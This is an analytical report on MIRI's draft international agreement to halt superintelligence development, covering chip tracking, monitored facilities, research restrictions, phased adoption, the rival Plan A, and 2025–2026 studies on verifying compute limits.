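MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model in this way and require five times as many sites. The violator would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians to set up and maintain each one, and any of them might report the operation. These estimates are rough because they come from a simulation that extends published results to sizes nobody has tried. It is more certain that an operation with so many sites and staff would be hard to keep secret.

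*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends memory and speed limits for clusters, alongside chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting. *The Closing Window* suggests lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters if a memory limit is not enough, but this would make chip tracking harder and more intrusive. Internet providers could also look for suspicious traffic patterns, though a competent violator might disguise them.

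The rules on individual chips seem too weak for this threat. States need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, and the draft does not require owners to register chips outside covered clusters. Scher and colleagues expect few such chips to remain unaccounted for once states have registered the larger clusters. If more remain than they expect, a violator would use those chips.

### Moving chips into monitored facilities

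Under Article V, each state has 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory and place it in a facility declared to the Technical Body. Inspectors must be able to reach these facilities, for example within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If a state has too many sites to monitor, the Technical Body can tell it to combine them.

Owners would keep their chips. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where they are, with added security and monitoring. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move. A university laboratory with 24 H100s, for example, would send its servers to a monitored data centre and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

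After that, a state would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, and the Technical Body would have to approve the move. Broken chips would count as working until officials had overseen their destruction, since someone might otherwise repair them and use them elsewhere.

Physically concentrating chips is a slow and expensive way to monitor them, and Scher and colleagues would not need it if the chips had secure built-in monitoring. They cite an estimate that suitable security features would take two to five years to develop, and think it might take one or two years to add them to existing chips. Aguirre was more optimistic about current chips. If Scher and colleagues are right, monitoring will require inspectors on site until these features are ready.

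Concentrating the chips also makes it easier for other states to destroy or disable them if a government breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues want this effect, because a state that expects to lose its data centres has less reason to start a forbidden run. But a government that distrusts its rivals might see concentration as giving them a list of targets.

### Finding the chips that already exist

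Appendix D describes how states would find the clusters. Each government has to locate the chips on its own territory, and other governments have to be confident that it has not hidden any. The second task is harder because a state cannot search another's territory at will.

A government could require its residents to report covered clusters, then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chipmakers, server manufacturers and distributors. It could interview builders and cooling engineers, pay owners to hand over their chips, and run sting operations against illegal sellers. Foreign governments could check samples of the sales records and use satellites, electricity data and informants.

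Electricity use reveals only large sites. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the power lines are visible from space. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use similar amounts of power and could conceal a data centre. Sixteen H100s need only about 11 kilowatts, which would not stand out in an ordinary commercial building.

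The appendix sets target dates by cluster size, starting with the largest. The table compares these dates with the time each cluster would need to break the two bans if it ran at 50 per cent utilisation in 8-bit format.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
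| 1,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except at the very largest sites, inspectors would reach each cluster at about the time it could first complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The schedule gives much less protection against illegal post-training, because a hidden cluster of 100 chips could complete eight post-training runs of 10²³ FLOP before its target date for inspection.

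The schedule also conflicts with Article V. The article gives states 120 days for every covered cluster, but Appendix D allows two years for those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents. A government that followed the appendix would breach the article from day 121. Two years is probably more realistic, and many states would miss the 120-day deadline, so the negotiators would do better to change the article.

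Scher and colleagues reject tracking only new chips, even though these will soon greatly outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the world's stock. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s can complete a forbidden run in a little over a day, however many chips the rest of the world has.

Smuggled chips could supply such a cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China, whereas Belfield thought the trade relatively insignificant. Even 100,000 would be enough for a very large secret data centre. The chips may now be spread among many commercial owners, but American officials could not trace them through sales records and would have to rely on intelligence or on China's own search.

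A public deadline would give violators time to hide their hardware, so states would begin looking for it before the agreement took effect. On the first day, officials would go to the major data centres to stop anyone removing chips.

### Tracking new chips

Article VI is meant to keep new chips from going unmonitored. Monitoring would start when factories make the processors and their fast memory, and continue through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until the chips were in a declared facility. If the Technical Body could not monitor a factory, that factory would have to stop making AI chips.

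This monitoring is practical mainly because few companies are involved. Besides TSMC and ASML, the main ones are Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, and the two or three companies that dominate the supply of fast memory. China's own AI chip industry is growing, a problem that the earlier export-control plans could only delay. The agreement would help with this because China, as a member, would have to open its factories to the same monitoring.

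Members could normally sell AI chips to each other, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. The equipment rule is stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing chips for much longer. Without the rule, a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The rule would also give each of the two powers a veto over equipment sales to the other. The United States could stop ASML from selling machines to China, as it tries to do now, and China could stop ASML from supplying American factories.

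The Council could also cap the world's annual production of AI chips. The cap would let owners replace old chips and add some for approved uses, but it would limit how much hardware a state could have if it decided to break out of the agreement.

States outside the agreement normally couldn't buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They could still rent chips in member states, under the same monitoring as everyone else. Access to hardware would therefore be a reason to join, much as it is in the plans of O'Keefe and Belfield, but under the MIRI draft China would help enforce the restrictions.

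Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, but China does not recognise Taiwan as a state and would not accept its signature on a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear technology. Taiwan has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and allows IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Without a similar arrangement, the draft agreement would treat the world's most important chip factories as belonging to a non-member.

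### Checking what the chips are doing

Article VII requires continuous monitoring inside the declared facilities, so that inspectors can tell whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. Inspectors might use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, or devices on the chips themselves. Operators might also have to declare the work their chips do, and the Technical Body could rerun some of it to check these declarations, as Shavit proposed in 2023.

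If these methods could not provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. The owners would bear the loss, so they would have a strong reason to help improve the methods. The rule could also shut down many ordinary AI services if the methods were not ready when the agreement began.

One way to keep the services running is to limit how fast chips exchange data. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow connections would obstruct training but still let finished models run. The low-bandwidth training experiments at Google DeepMind, which troubled Al Ramiah and colleagues, weaken this safeguard too. The draft lets the Technical Body change its methods for that reason, and restricts research into training across separate sites.

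The draft would allow fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks at sensitive sites such as military and intelligence data centres. Major powers would be unlikely to join without this concession, but a secret state project would probably use those same sites. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the different treatment might seem unfair to other members.

They think detecting the training of a new model is much easier than telling whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to superintelligence research, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption is now much weaker, because developers routinely use models in their own research. Inspectors would increasingly have to know what a running model was working on, which is harder to find out without reading its users'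 data.

### Inspecting a suspected site

Any member could ask for a challenge inspection if it had credible information about a hidden cluster or a forbidden training run. Once the Council approved, the host state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another member could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. They could stop someone from driving away with the chips, but the site's operators would still have time to delete a model or send it elsewhere.

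The host and the state that requested the inspection would both have to accept the inspectors. No country would have to allow more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit. MIRI lists inspections as one way to uncover a network of tens of thousands of small sites. With so few visits, inspectors would need good information about where to go, and would then have to trace the rest of the network from the site they found.

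The larger weakness is the Council's consensus rule. It lets the United States or China legally block an inspection of its own territory, which no other state could do, even though secret projects in those two countries would matter most.

Scher and colleagues make up for this with other sources of information. The United States and China would each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence services, and the Technical Body would have to give both everything it learned. Members would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites or hide sites from them. A refusal would arouse suspicion, and a state with credible evidence could respond without the Council's permission.

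Whistleblowers would have better protection than under the 2023 treaty. They could report to any member government, and members would have to offer them and their families asylum. The agreement would legally protect an engineer who reported a secret Chinese project to the United States, but the engineer would still have to get out of China.

### From ISIA to a two-state council

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It has the same FLOP limits and the same limit of 16 H100-equivalents, but it would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), structured more like a United Nations body, to administer the treaty.

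| | Website version | Revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council | United States and China at first |
| Most Council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Technical work | Technical Secretariat of ISIA | Coalition Technical Body |
| Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval by ISIA, automatic after 30 days without a reply | Written approval from US and Chinese inspectors |
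| Training methods | No approved list | Whitelist |
| Cluster test | Speed | Speed or memory |
| Chip production | Monitoring | Monitoring and a possible cap |
| Amendments | Any member can block them | Council decides |

Under the website version, other states could outvote the United States and China together. A majority of the Council could order an inspection of an American laboratory or make an emergency reduction in the FLOP limits permanent. Neither country would be likely to accept that. The revision gives the two countries control but removes the only procedure that could have forced either of them to admit inspectors.

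Under Article IV of the website version, a developer could start a training run if ISIA had not responded within 30 days, although ISIA could extend the period as often as it liked. In the revised paper, the run cannot begin until it is approved. This is safer if the Technical Body has too few staff to review every proposal, but it also lets a government stop a run by not sending an inspector.

ISIA would have kept details of declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. Under the revised agreement, the Technical Body would instead pass them to the US and Chinese governments. This would make it easier for the two governments to check each other, but companies elsewhere would have to reveal details of their runs to the two countries most likely to compete with them.

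## The MIRI draft agreement: limits on research, staging and objections

The MIRI draft regulates research as well as chips, facilities, training runs and developers, because better methods can make up for limits on computation. Most of the earlier proposals do not regulate research.

### How better methods weaken a compute cap

Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement began would take about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP (10²⁴ ÷ 3³) three years later. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep unmonitored, would then need about 54 days to train it instead of four years, at 50 per cent utilisation in 16-bit format. In 8-bit format they would need 27 days.

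That run would still be illegal without approval, because it exceeds 10²² FLOP. After a little over four years, however, training the same model would take less than 10²² FLOP, and its developer would not have to report it to anyone.

Training methods will also improve before any agreement starts. MIRI assumed a delay of one to two years, after which a run at the cap would match a 2025 run of between 3 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so a cap meant to stay below such models could allow developers to match them legally.

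The threefold figure may be too low. MIRI reports that newer data suggest a much faster fall, but gives no number. If the fall were tenfold a year, for example, a training run that needs 10²⁴ FLOP would need only 10²¹ three years later, which 16 H100s could complete in a day and a half.

However, these rates come from a period when companies had plenty of chips for experiments, and the agreement would prevent most of those experiments. One participant in an online debate said, without giving a source, that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. If that is even roughly right, the chip rules would already prevent much of the progress that the research rules target.

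Average rates of progress also don't show sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would cut the time that 16 H100s need from four years to about 200 days. The Director-General could lower the limits the same day, but inspectors would need far longer to find all the smaller clusters newly covered. A different approach to AI that needed few specialised chips would be a bigger problem, since chip limits would barely affect it.

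### What Article VIII restricts

Article VIII covers research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
- ways to train across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities, or to evade the FLOP thresholds
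- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The draft includes efficient chips because a hidden data centre that used them would draw less power and be harder to find.

A Research Controls division within the Technical Body would classify this work as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue if the state monitored it and let the division review it. States would have to stop prohibited research and bar anyone from funding, teaching or publishing it, or supplying chips for it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

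The earlier *Article VIII*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, was broader. It covered any improvement in the capabilities or efficiency of frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The revision leaves more ordinary science unrestricted, but it might miss gradual progress. A regulator might not consider any of four new methods "dramatic" if each saved a quarter of the computation, yet together they would save 68 per cent, about as much as a year of progress at the threefold rate.

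The revised list also mentions methods for training a model but not for using a finished one. A model can often solve harder problems if it has more computing time to reason. Scher and colleagues write in their notes that the rules should cover such improvements, so the division would have to rely on the article's general wording or add these methods to the list.

In an online discussion of the draft, one reader summarised Article VIII as setting up a committee to decide what counts as AGI research, and banning that research. A member of the MIRI team replied that they did not yet have good answers about the details. A scientist could ask the division for a ruling before starting a project, which would help, but the division could later change which research is banned.

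### Finding forbidden research

A laboratory can do important research with few chips, so monitoring under Article IX would focus mostly on people. Each state would assign an agency to stay in contact with researchers in nearby fields and punish violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident.

American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or now work close to it. Governments could also track these people's employment and place American and Chinese auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI companies. Under the earlier *Article IX*, researchers' whereabouts would also have been tracked, and staff of an international agency would have conducted the interviews.

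Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical. Interviewing all 5,000 once a year would mean about 20 interviews every working day. The task grows quickly if the division defines nearby fields more widely, because about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences and the main chip companies employ around a million.

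The interviews are weakest at uncovering secret state projects, because a researcher's own government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. A Chinese or American engineer is unlikely to describe such a project in front of their own government's officials.

Whistleblowers could avoid this problem by using confidential channels, and the draft would make contracts unenforceable if they forbade reporting a violation. Requiring approval for training runs would provide another check, because if inspectors found a method that was not on the whitelist, it might be evidence of hidden research. Neither check is much use against a few people who trust one another and work on ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues accept that such groups would be hard to detect.

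MIRI warns that research limits would be harder to verify if AI systems able to do AI research became widespread. Interviews with 5,000 experts would not reveal experiments that an AI system designed and ran for somebody outside that group.

Developer obligations bind an organisation. If a researcher leaves an American AI company for a laboratory in a country outside the agreement, the company's audits and security rules no longer apply to that person. The MIRI draft's ban on helping with prohibited research would still apply, and MIRI wants researchers to know that they could be arrested even if they moved abroad to escape it.

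MIRI also proposes funding safer research jobs for former AI developers, which would make it more expensive for another country to hire them. The precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. MIRI accepts that research outside the agreement could eventually cancel the members' advantage in chips, but expects this to take a country with little computing power many years.

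### Introducing the rules in stages

Governments do not yet have the political will for these rules, so Appendix C describes how they could build up to them. Scher and colleagues call this path hypothetical and set no dates. It starts with the United States and China together because an American pause alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

| Stage | Chips and facilities | Training runs | Research |
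|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First transparency measures | Tracking and limited declarations | No specific rule | Tracking and limited declarations |
| 2. Regular disclosure | Yearly confidential reports on the hardware and data centres behind the most consequential systems | Advance notice of major runs | No new rule |
| 3. Negotiation and testing | Trials of chip-use verification | Negotiation of the ban | Negotiation of the restrictions |
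| 4. Full agreement | Chips moved into monitored facilities | Ban and approvals take effect | Restrictions take effect |

In the first stage, both countries would also promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the fifth stage, with the halt in place, countries would work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in the sixth they would build it safely.

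Governments would report information before accepting limits because reporting requires them to give up less. A government can report a data centre and keep using it, while a ban requires it to stop work that a rival might continue. Inspectors could also check later declarations against the early reports. Arms-control agreements have often developed in a similar order.

The drawback is that nothing limits training until the fourth stage. If the first three stages took three years and the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, negotiators would have to lower the cap from 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP to prevent the same capabilities. Scher and colleagues argue against waiting elsewhere in the paper, partly because there are more chips in more places each year. The stages are a sensible way to start, but governments could stay in the second one for years and treat disclosure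 as enough.

### Science and surveillance

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They respond to the objection that it would harm science by arguing that the halt would not hold without the restrictions, and they hope the damage outside AI will be negligible.

That seems optimistic for the chip rules, because some of the processes used to make AI chips also make smartphone chips. A ban on improving those processes could slow progress in phones and in the computers that other scientists use. The division could allow techniques that help only ordinary chips, but it would have to distinguish them from techniques that also help AI chips. The agreement would also mean losing whatever more capable general models might have contributed to medicine or other fields, a loss that Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

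Another objection is that a government could use the agreement to control its own people, since it would know where the large clusters are, be able to inspect training data and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because if a private company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unprecedented power. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict nuclear research. As safeguards, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control.

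The reply to the objection about concentrated power will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. Someone who thinks it is a century away would have to accept surveillance now to prevent a distant danger. The nuclear examples show that governments can run such systems, but not that they will avoid abusing them.

The draft's safeguards also conflict. Article IX directs officials to keep as much sensitive information as possible out of their reports on researchers, but Article X requires the Technical Body to give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered. A French scientist's confidential interview could therefore reach both governments in full. Scher and colleagues also suggest in a footnote that states could explore treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Anyone working near the boundary of prohibited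 research would then need to know exactly where it lies.

### Ending the halt

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Experts would also have to agree on methods that work for superintelligence, and the world would need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. These conditions are in the paper's discussion, not in the agreement's articles. Either the United States or China could veto the changes needed to end the halt.

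In the online debate, a supporter of slower, supervised development complained that the draft had no good exit plan. A defender answered that the draft's governing body could approve new systems when developers produced credible safety cases, and that people in the future would know better than people today what to require. The critic replied that this would be much the same as supervised development.

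The critic's stronger point was that the draft could slow the research needed to end the halt. Alignment researchers benefit from studying capable models and using them as assistants, but the draft would prevent developers from training better ones. The defender suggested that researchers who needed more computing power could ask the governing body for it. The draft's exemptions for safety work would allow this only if neither of two rival governments objected. Each might suspect that the other's safety experiment would also make the other's models more capable.

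Scher and colleagues write that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but that governments should prepare for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

### Plan A

The supervised alternative in this debate is known as Plan A. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) ranks five plans by the political will they need. Plan A, which needs the most, would use strong international cooperation to gain about ten years for safety research while AI advanced slowly. Under Plan B, the American government would secure one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company would use its own lead of two to nine months.

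The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, develops Plan A into a detailed scenario. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, an online discussion, lists Greenblatt among its six authors. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Developers take about five years to build systems as good as top human experts, then wait about five more before going on to superintelligence, once they have very high confidence in its alignment. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarises the methods as slowing research, making companies more open, and spreading power across more companies and countries.

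Plan A treats research in nearly the opposite way to the MIRI draft. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes openness as the main way to decide what to regulate, because each side could see all of the other's AI research. The plan still tries to slow the development of better algorithms. Companies would gain less from a discovery they had to share, and regulators would steer progress towards larger training runs, which they can count.

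One reader of *AI 2040* objected that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted to limit such knowledge to researchers with security clearance. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, but was open to stricter rules if there were political will for them. Another participant pointed out that if American and Chinese officials oversaw each other's laboratories, both governments would learn even a secret method and could covertly use it.

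The MIRI draft has this problem too. A scientist who found such a method by accident would report it, the report would go to the Research Controls division, and the Technical Body would have to pass it to the United States and China. Secrecy would therefore not keep the method from the two governments with the most chips, but it would keep a small group from using it, which is an advantage over publishing the method.

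The main argument for Plan A is that any deal might fail. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, estimates a 35 to 40 per cent chance that a deal would collapse or lose much of its effect within five years. If a deal failed after three years, Plan A would already have produced safety research with the help of better models, while a halt would mostly have provided more time.

Lifland's estimate is a personal judgement. If the risk stayed constant, a deal would have about a 40 per cent chance of lasting ten years and roughly a 15 per cent chance of lasting twenty. This is a serious problem for a halt that may need decades. Plan A needs ten years, so by the same estimate it would also probably fail before the final step.

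A late failure could also be more dangerous under Plan A, because several countries might have AI systems as good as top experts and could race from there to superintelligence. Under the MIRI draft, they would restart from much weaker models, although they would still have their chips. Scher and colleagues considered removing the chips too. Without existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the world would lose the use of safe AI in the meantime. One supporter of Plan A added that a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would give its owner a much larger advantage if everyone else had given up their chips.

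Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether people can safely get useful work from AI systems more capable than today's. Scher and colleagues expect that early human-level systems will either be too weak to solve alignment quickly or be dangerous themselves, and they doubt that anyone could have good reason to be confident of controlling them. The supporter who debated the MIRI draft thought control was plausible, even for some moderately superhuman systems, but was not confident of it.

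Plan A also requires regulators to judge repeatedly whether the next system is safe, using the same unreliable tests that weaken the conditional treaty. A halt postpones those judgements. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of Plan A's authors said that Plan S, a longer pause, was a serious proposal and might even be better than Plan A. Lifland prefers Plan A but thinks the two would be close in value if a deal were very unlikely to fail.

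## What technical studies of 2025 and 2026 say each layer needs

Both the MIRI halt and the slower development in Plan A would require the United States and China to check each other's compliance. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that governments could soon track new chips with mostly existing methods. But no government can yet reliably confirm what a rival's data centre has computed without also learning the rival's secrets.

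Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged which kinds of AI agreement states could verify today and which they could verify after five years of serious effort. The 27 authors drew on research in cryptography, machine learning and international relations, and assumed difficult conditions, such as rapid algorithmic progress and efficient training across many data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combined a literature review with 18 expert interviews. They considered only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

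Koopmanschap and Barten compared the checks in eight proposals and asked how small a facility could be before each check stopped working. Ansari reviewed the literature from 2022 to 2026 and rated 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale. The table gives examples.

| Ansari's rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | On-site inspections, cloud billing records, analysis of customs data |
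| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, software that checks a chip's location |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Tamper-resistant operation counters on chips, proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | An idea without a clear route to a product | Training runs that start only when several governments sign cryptographically |

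All four studies rest on reading and judgement, and none involved building or testing equipment. Some contributors also have a stake in the proposals. Koopmanschap co-wrote the Pause Button paper, Barten co-wrote the conditional treaty, and Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI draft, contributed to the report by Harack and colleagues.

### Two meanings of "layer"

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers of verification", which are different from the layers of rules on chips, facilities, training runs and developers. A verification layer is a complete way of checking a rule. To be complete, it has to answer four questions:

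- Did the developer really do the computing it declared?
- Did that computing follow the rules?
- Did the known data centres do anything else?
- Does anyone have a large hidden cluster?

Three of the six layers use equipment: security features built into AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services.

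The MIRI draft's ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, belongs to the layer of rules on training runs. Governments could check it with sensors, interviews and spies, which would be three layers of verification. A whistleblower programme is one layer of verification, but it could reveal breaches in several layers of rules, such as an unregistered chip, an undeclared data centre or a false safety report.

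Layers of rules depend on one another, as a training cap depends on chip rules, but layers of verification serve as backups. If sensors failed, interviews might still expose a violation. If three layers of verification each had a 70 per cent chance of catching a violation, and their failures were independent, the chance that all three missed it would be 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. In practice, interviews and whistleblower programmes might well fail together, because both depend on what the same staff know and are willing to reveal.

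A good answer to one of the four questions does not make up for a poor answer to another in this way. If inspectors have only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster, perfect checks at declared data centres will not raise that chance.

### Counting and locating chips

New chips are the easiest part to track. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could already follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored facility, because so few companies can make the chips or their main components. If tracking failed, governments could halt production. They think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. Tracking also works about equally well whether an agreement bans training above 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP, because inspectors follow each chip individually.

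Governments could also locate a chip by timing its replies, as Aguirre proposed. Ansari cites an estimate that the necessary network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. This method could be implemented in software in the near term, but a version that strongly resists tampering needs more research.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It had traced only 15 per cent to specific facilities, although it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. They use this figure as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster, but it is not evidence that one exists.

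Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check random samples of chips throughout their working lives, with an exemption for people who own only a few. A limit on how much computing power a country could own would need little more than these checks and a search for hidden clusters, because inspectors would not have to know what the chips were doing. The optional production cap in the MIRI draft comes closest to such a limit.

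### Finding undeclared facilities

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as an agreement lowers the permitted amount of computing, the search for hidden facilities is the first part to fail. Satellites can find a site with about 10,000 H100-equivalents mainly by its cooling equipment. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts but can fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks much like a hospital's or supermarket's.

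The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. It comes mainly from one researcher's image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Electricity records could help identify data centres if power companies cooperated. A 2023 estimate, probably an undercount, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit. The same researchers estimated that between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres drew more than 0.1 megawatts, enough to power about 100 H100-equivalents. Many ordinary businesses also use that much electricity.

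How much this matters depends on the cap. The table shows how long a site with 10,000 H100s, running in 16-bit format at 40 per cent utilisation, would take to reach the amount of compute each proposal bans. The figure for *A Narrow Path* comes from Koopmanschap and Barten's list of thresholds.

| Proposal | Ban above | Time with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 days |
| Pause Button, example cap | 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days |
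| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 8 years |

Satellites could therefore do much of the monitoring for the highest caps, at least until better algorithms force governments to lower those caps. They would be far from enough to monitor the limits in the MIRI draft. Even for the highest caps, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately hidden site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site with 100,000 would take about 293 days to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

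They also found none of their listed methods for finding hidden facilities in the Pause Button paper or *Keep the Future Human*. The on-chip controls in both plans could make a hidden site useless, but only if its chips had them.

People may reveal what satellites miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding those at Microsoft, and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini models. Builders, maintenance workers and suppliers would also know about a secret data centre. An agreement could give staff a safe chance to talk by requiring companies to send them regularly to an office the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something.

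Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use, but cannot say how often the programmes would work. Harack and colleagues also think governments could set them up quickly, but would not let an agreement depend on them alone. That caution seems right, especially because automation may reduce the number of people who know about a project.

### Telling training from inference

Inspectors who have found a data centre still need to know whether it is training models or running finished ones (inference). Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Cloud providers could use it today with cooperative customers, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their workloads.

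Software that classifies computing jobs with 95 per cent accuracy still produces many false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 jobs, ten of them forbidden training runs, and the software misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the forbidden runs along with about 50 permitted jobs, and inspectors would need another method to tell them apart.

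Baker and colleagues regard this kind of classification as too coarse to answer any of their four questions by itself. Their more precise method is compute accounting, in which inspectors check whether a site's declared work explains all the time its chips were active:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (FLOP per chip-hour at full speed × utilisation)

Suppose an operator honestly declares a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s in 16-bit format. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run takes about 702,000 chip-hours. If the inspectors assume that an efficient operator would have reached 50 per cent, they can explain only 562,000. The unexplained 140,000 chip-hours would be enough for another 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, two and a half times the MIRI draft's limit for post-training. An error of this size would hardly matter for a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but it is too large for the MIRI limits.

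Better sensors would reduce the error. The most precise version might need a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of sensors. Using one per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Baker and colleagues also say inspectors still lack a complete way to work out a chip's activity from outside measurements.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that governments could control known facilities, but they rely on the MIRI draft's last resort of switching off chips that inspectors cannot monitor well enough. They consider only technical feasibility, and a government might refuse to shut down a data centre that its hospitals or banks depend on.

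Ansari found almost no research on hardware mechanisms for governing inference, which is a further problem for rules about what finished models may do. Even a monitor that perfectly separated training from inference would not limit what a model gains from more computing time when it answers.

### Checking a developer's statements

In 2026 Ansari still considered Shavit's method of repeating short stretches of a training run to be at the research stage, because nobody had produced a version both provably secure and practical for frontier models. Baker and colleagues list extra tests that would make false records harder to produce, such as checking that a model remembers the data it saw most recently. Researchers have tried these tests only in limited experiments.

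Inference is easier to repeat. Baker and colleagues identify six reasons the same model might give different answers to the same question, including random choices and rounding errors, and find a fairly simple remedy for each. They calculate that storing the data for later checks would add around 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of running a large model.

The records may contain trade or military secrets, so the inspectors must be able to test them without taking them away. Harack and colleagues describe a procedure for this:

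1. As the chips work, trusted hardware produces a short code that commits the developer to the exact data and program used, without revealing them.
2. The developer later brings the data and program to a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected and guard together.
3. Computers there check that the material matches the earlier code.
4. They run the agreed tests, and only the results leave the building.

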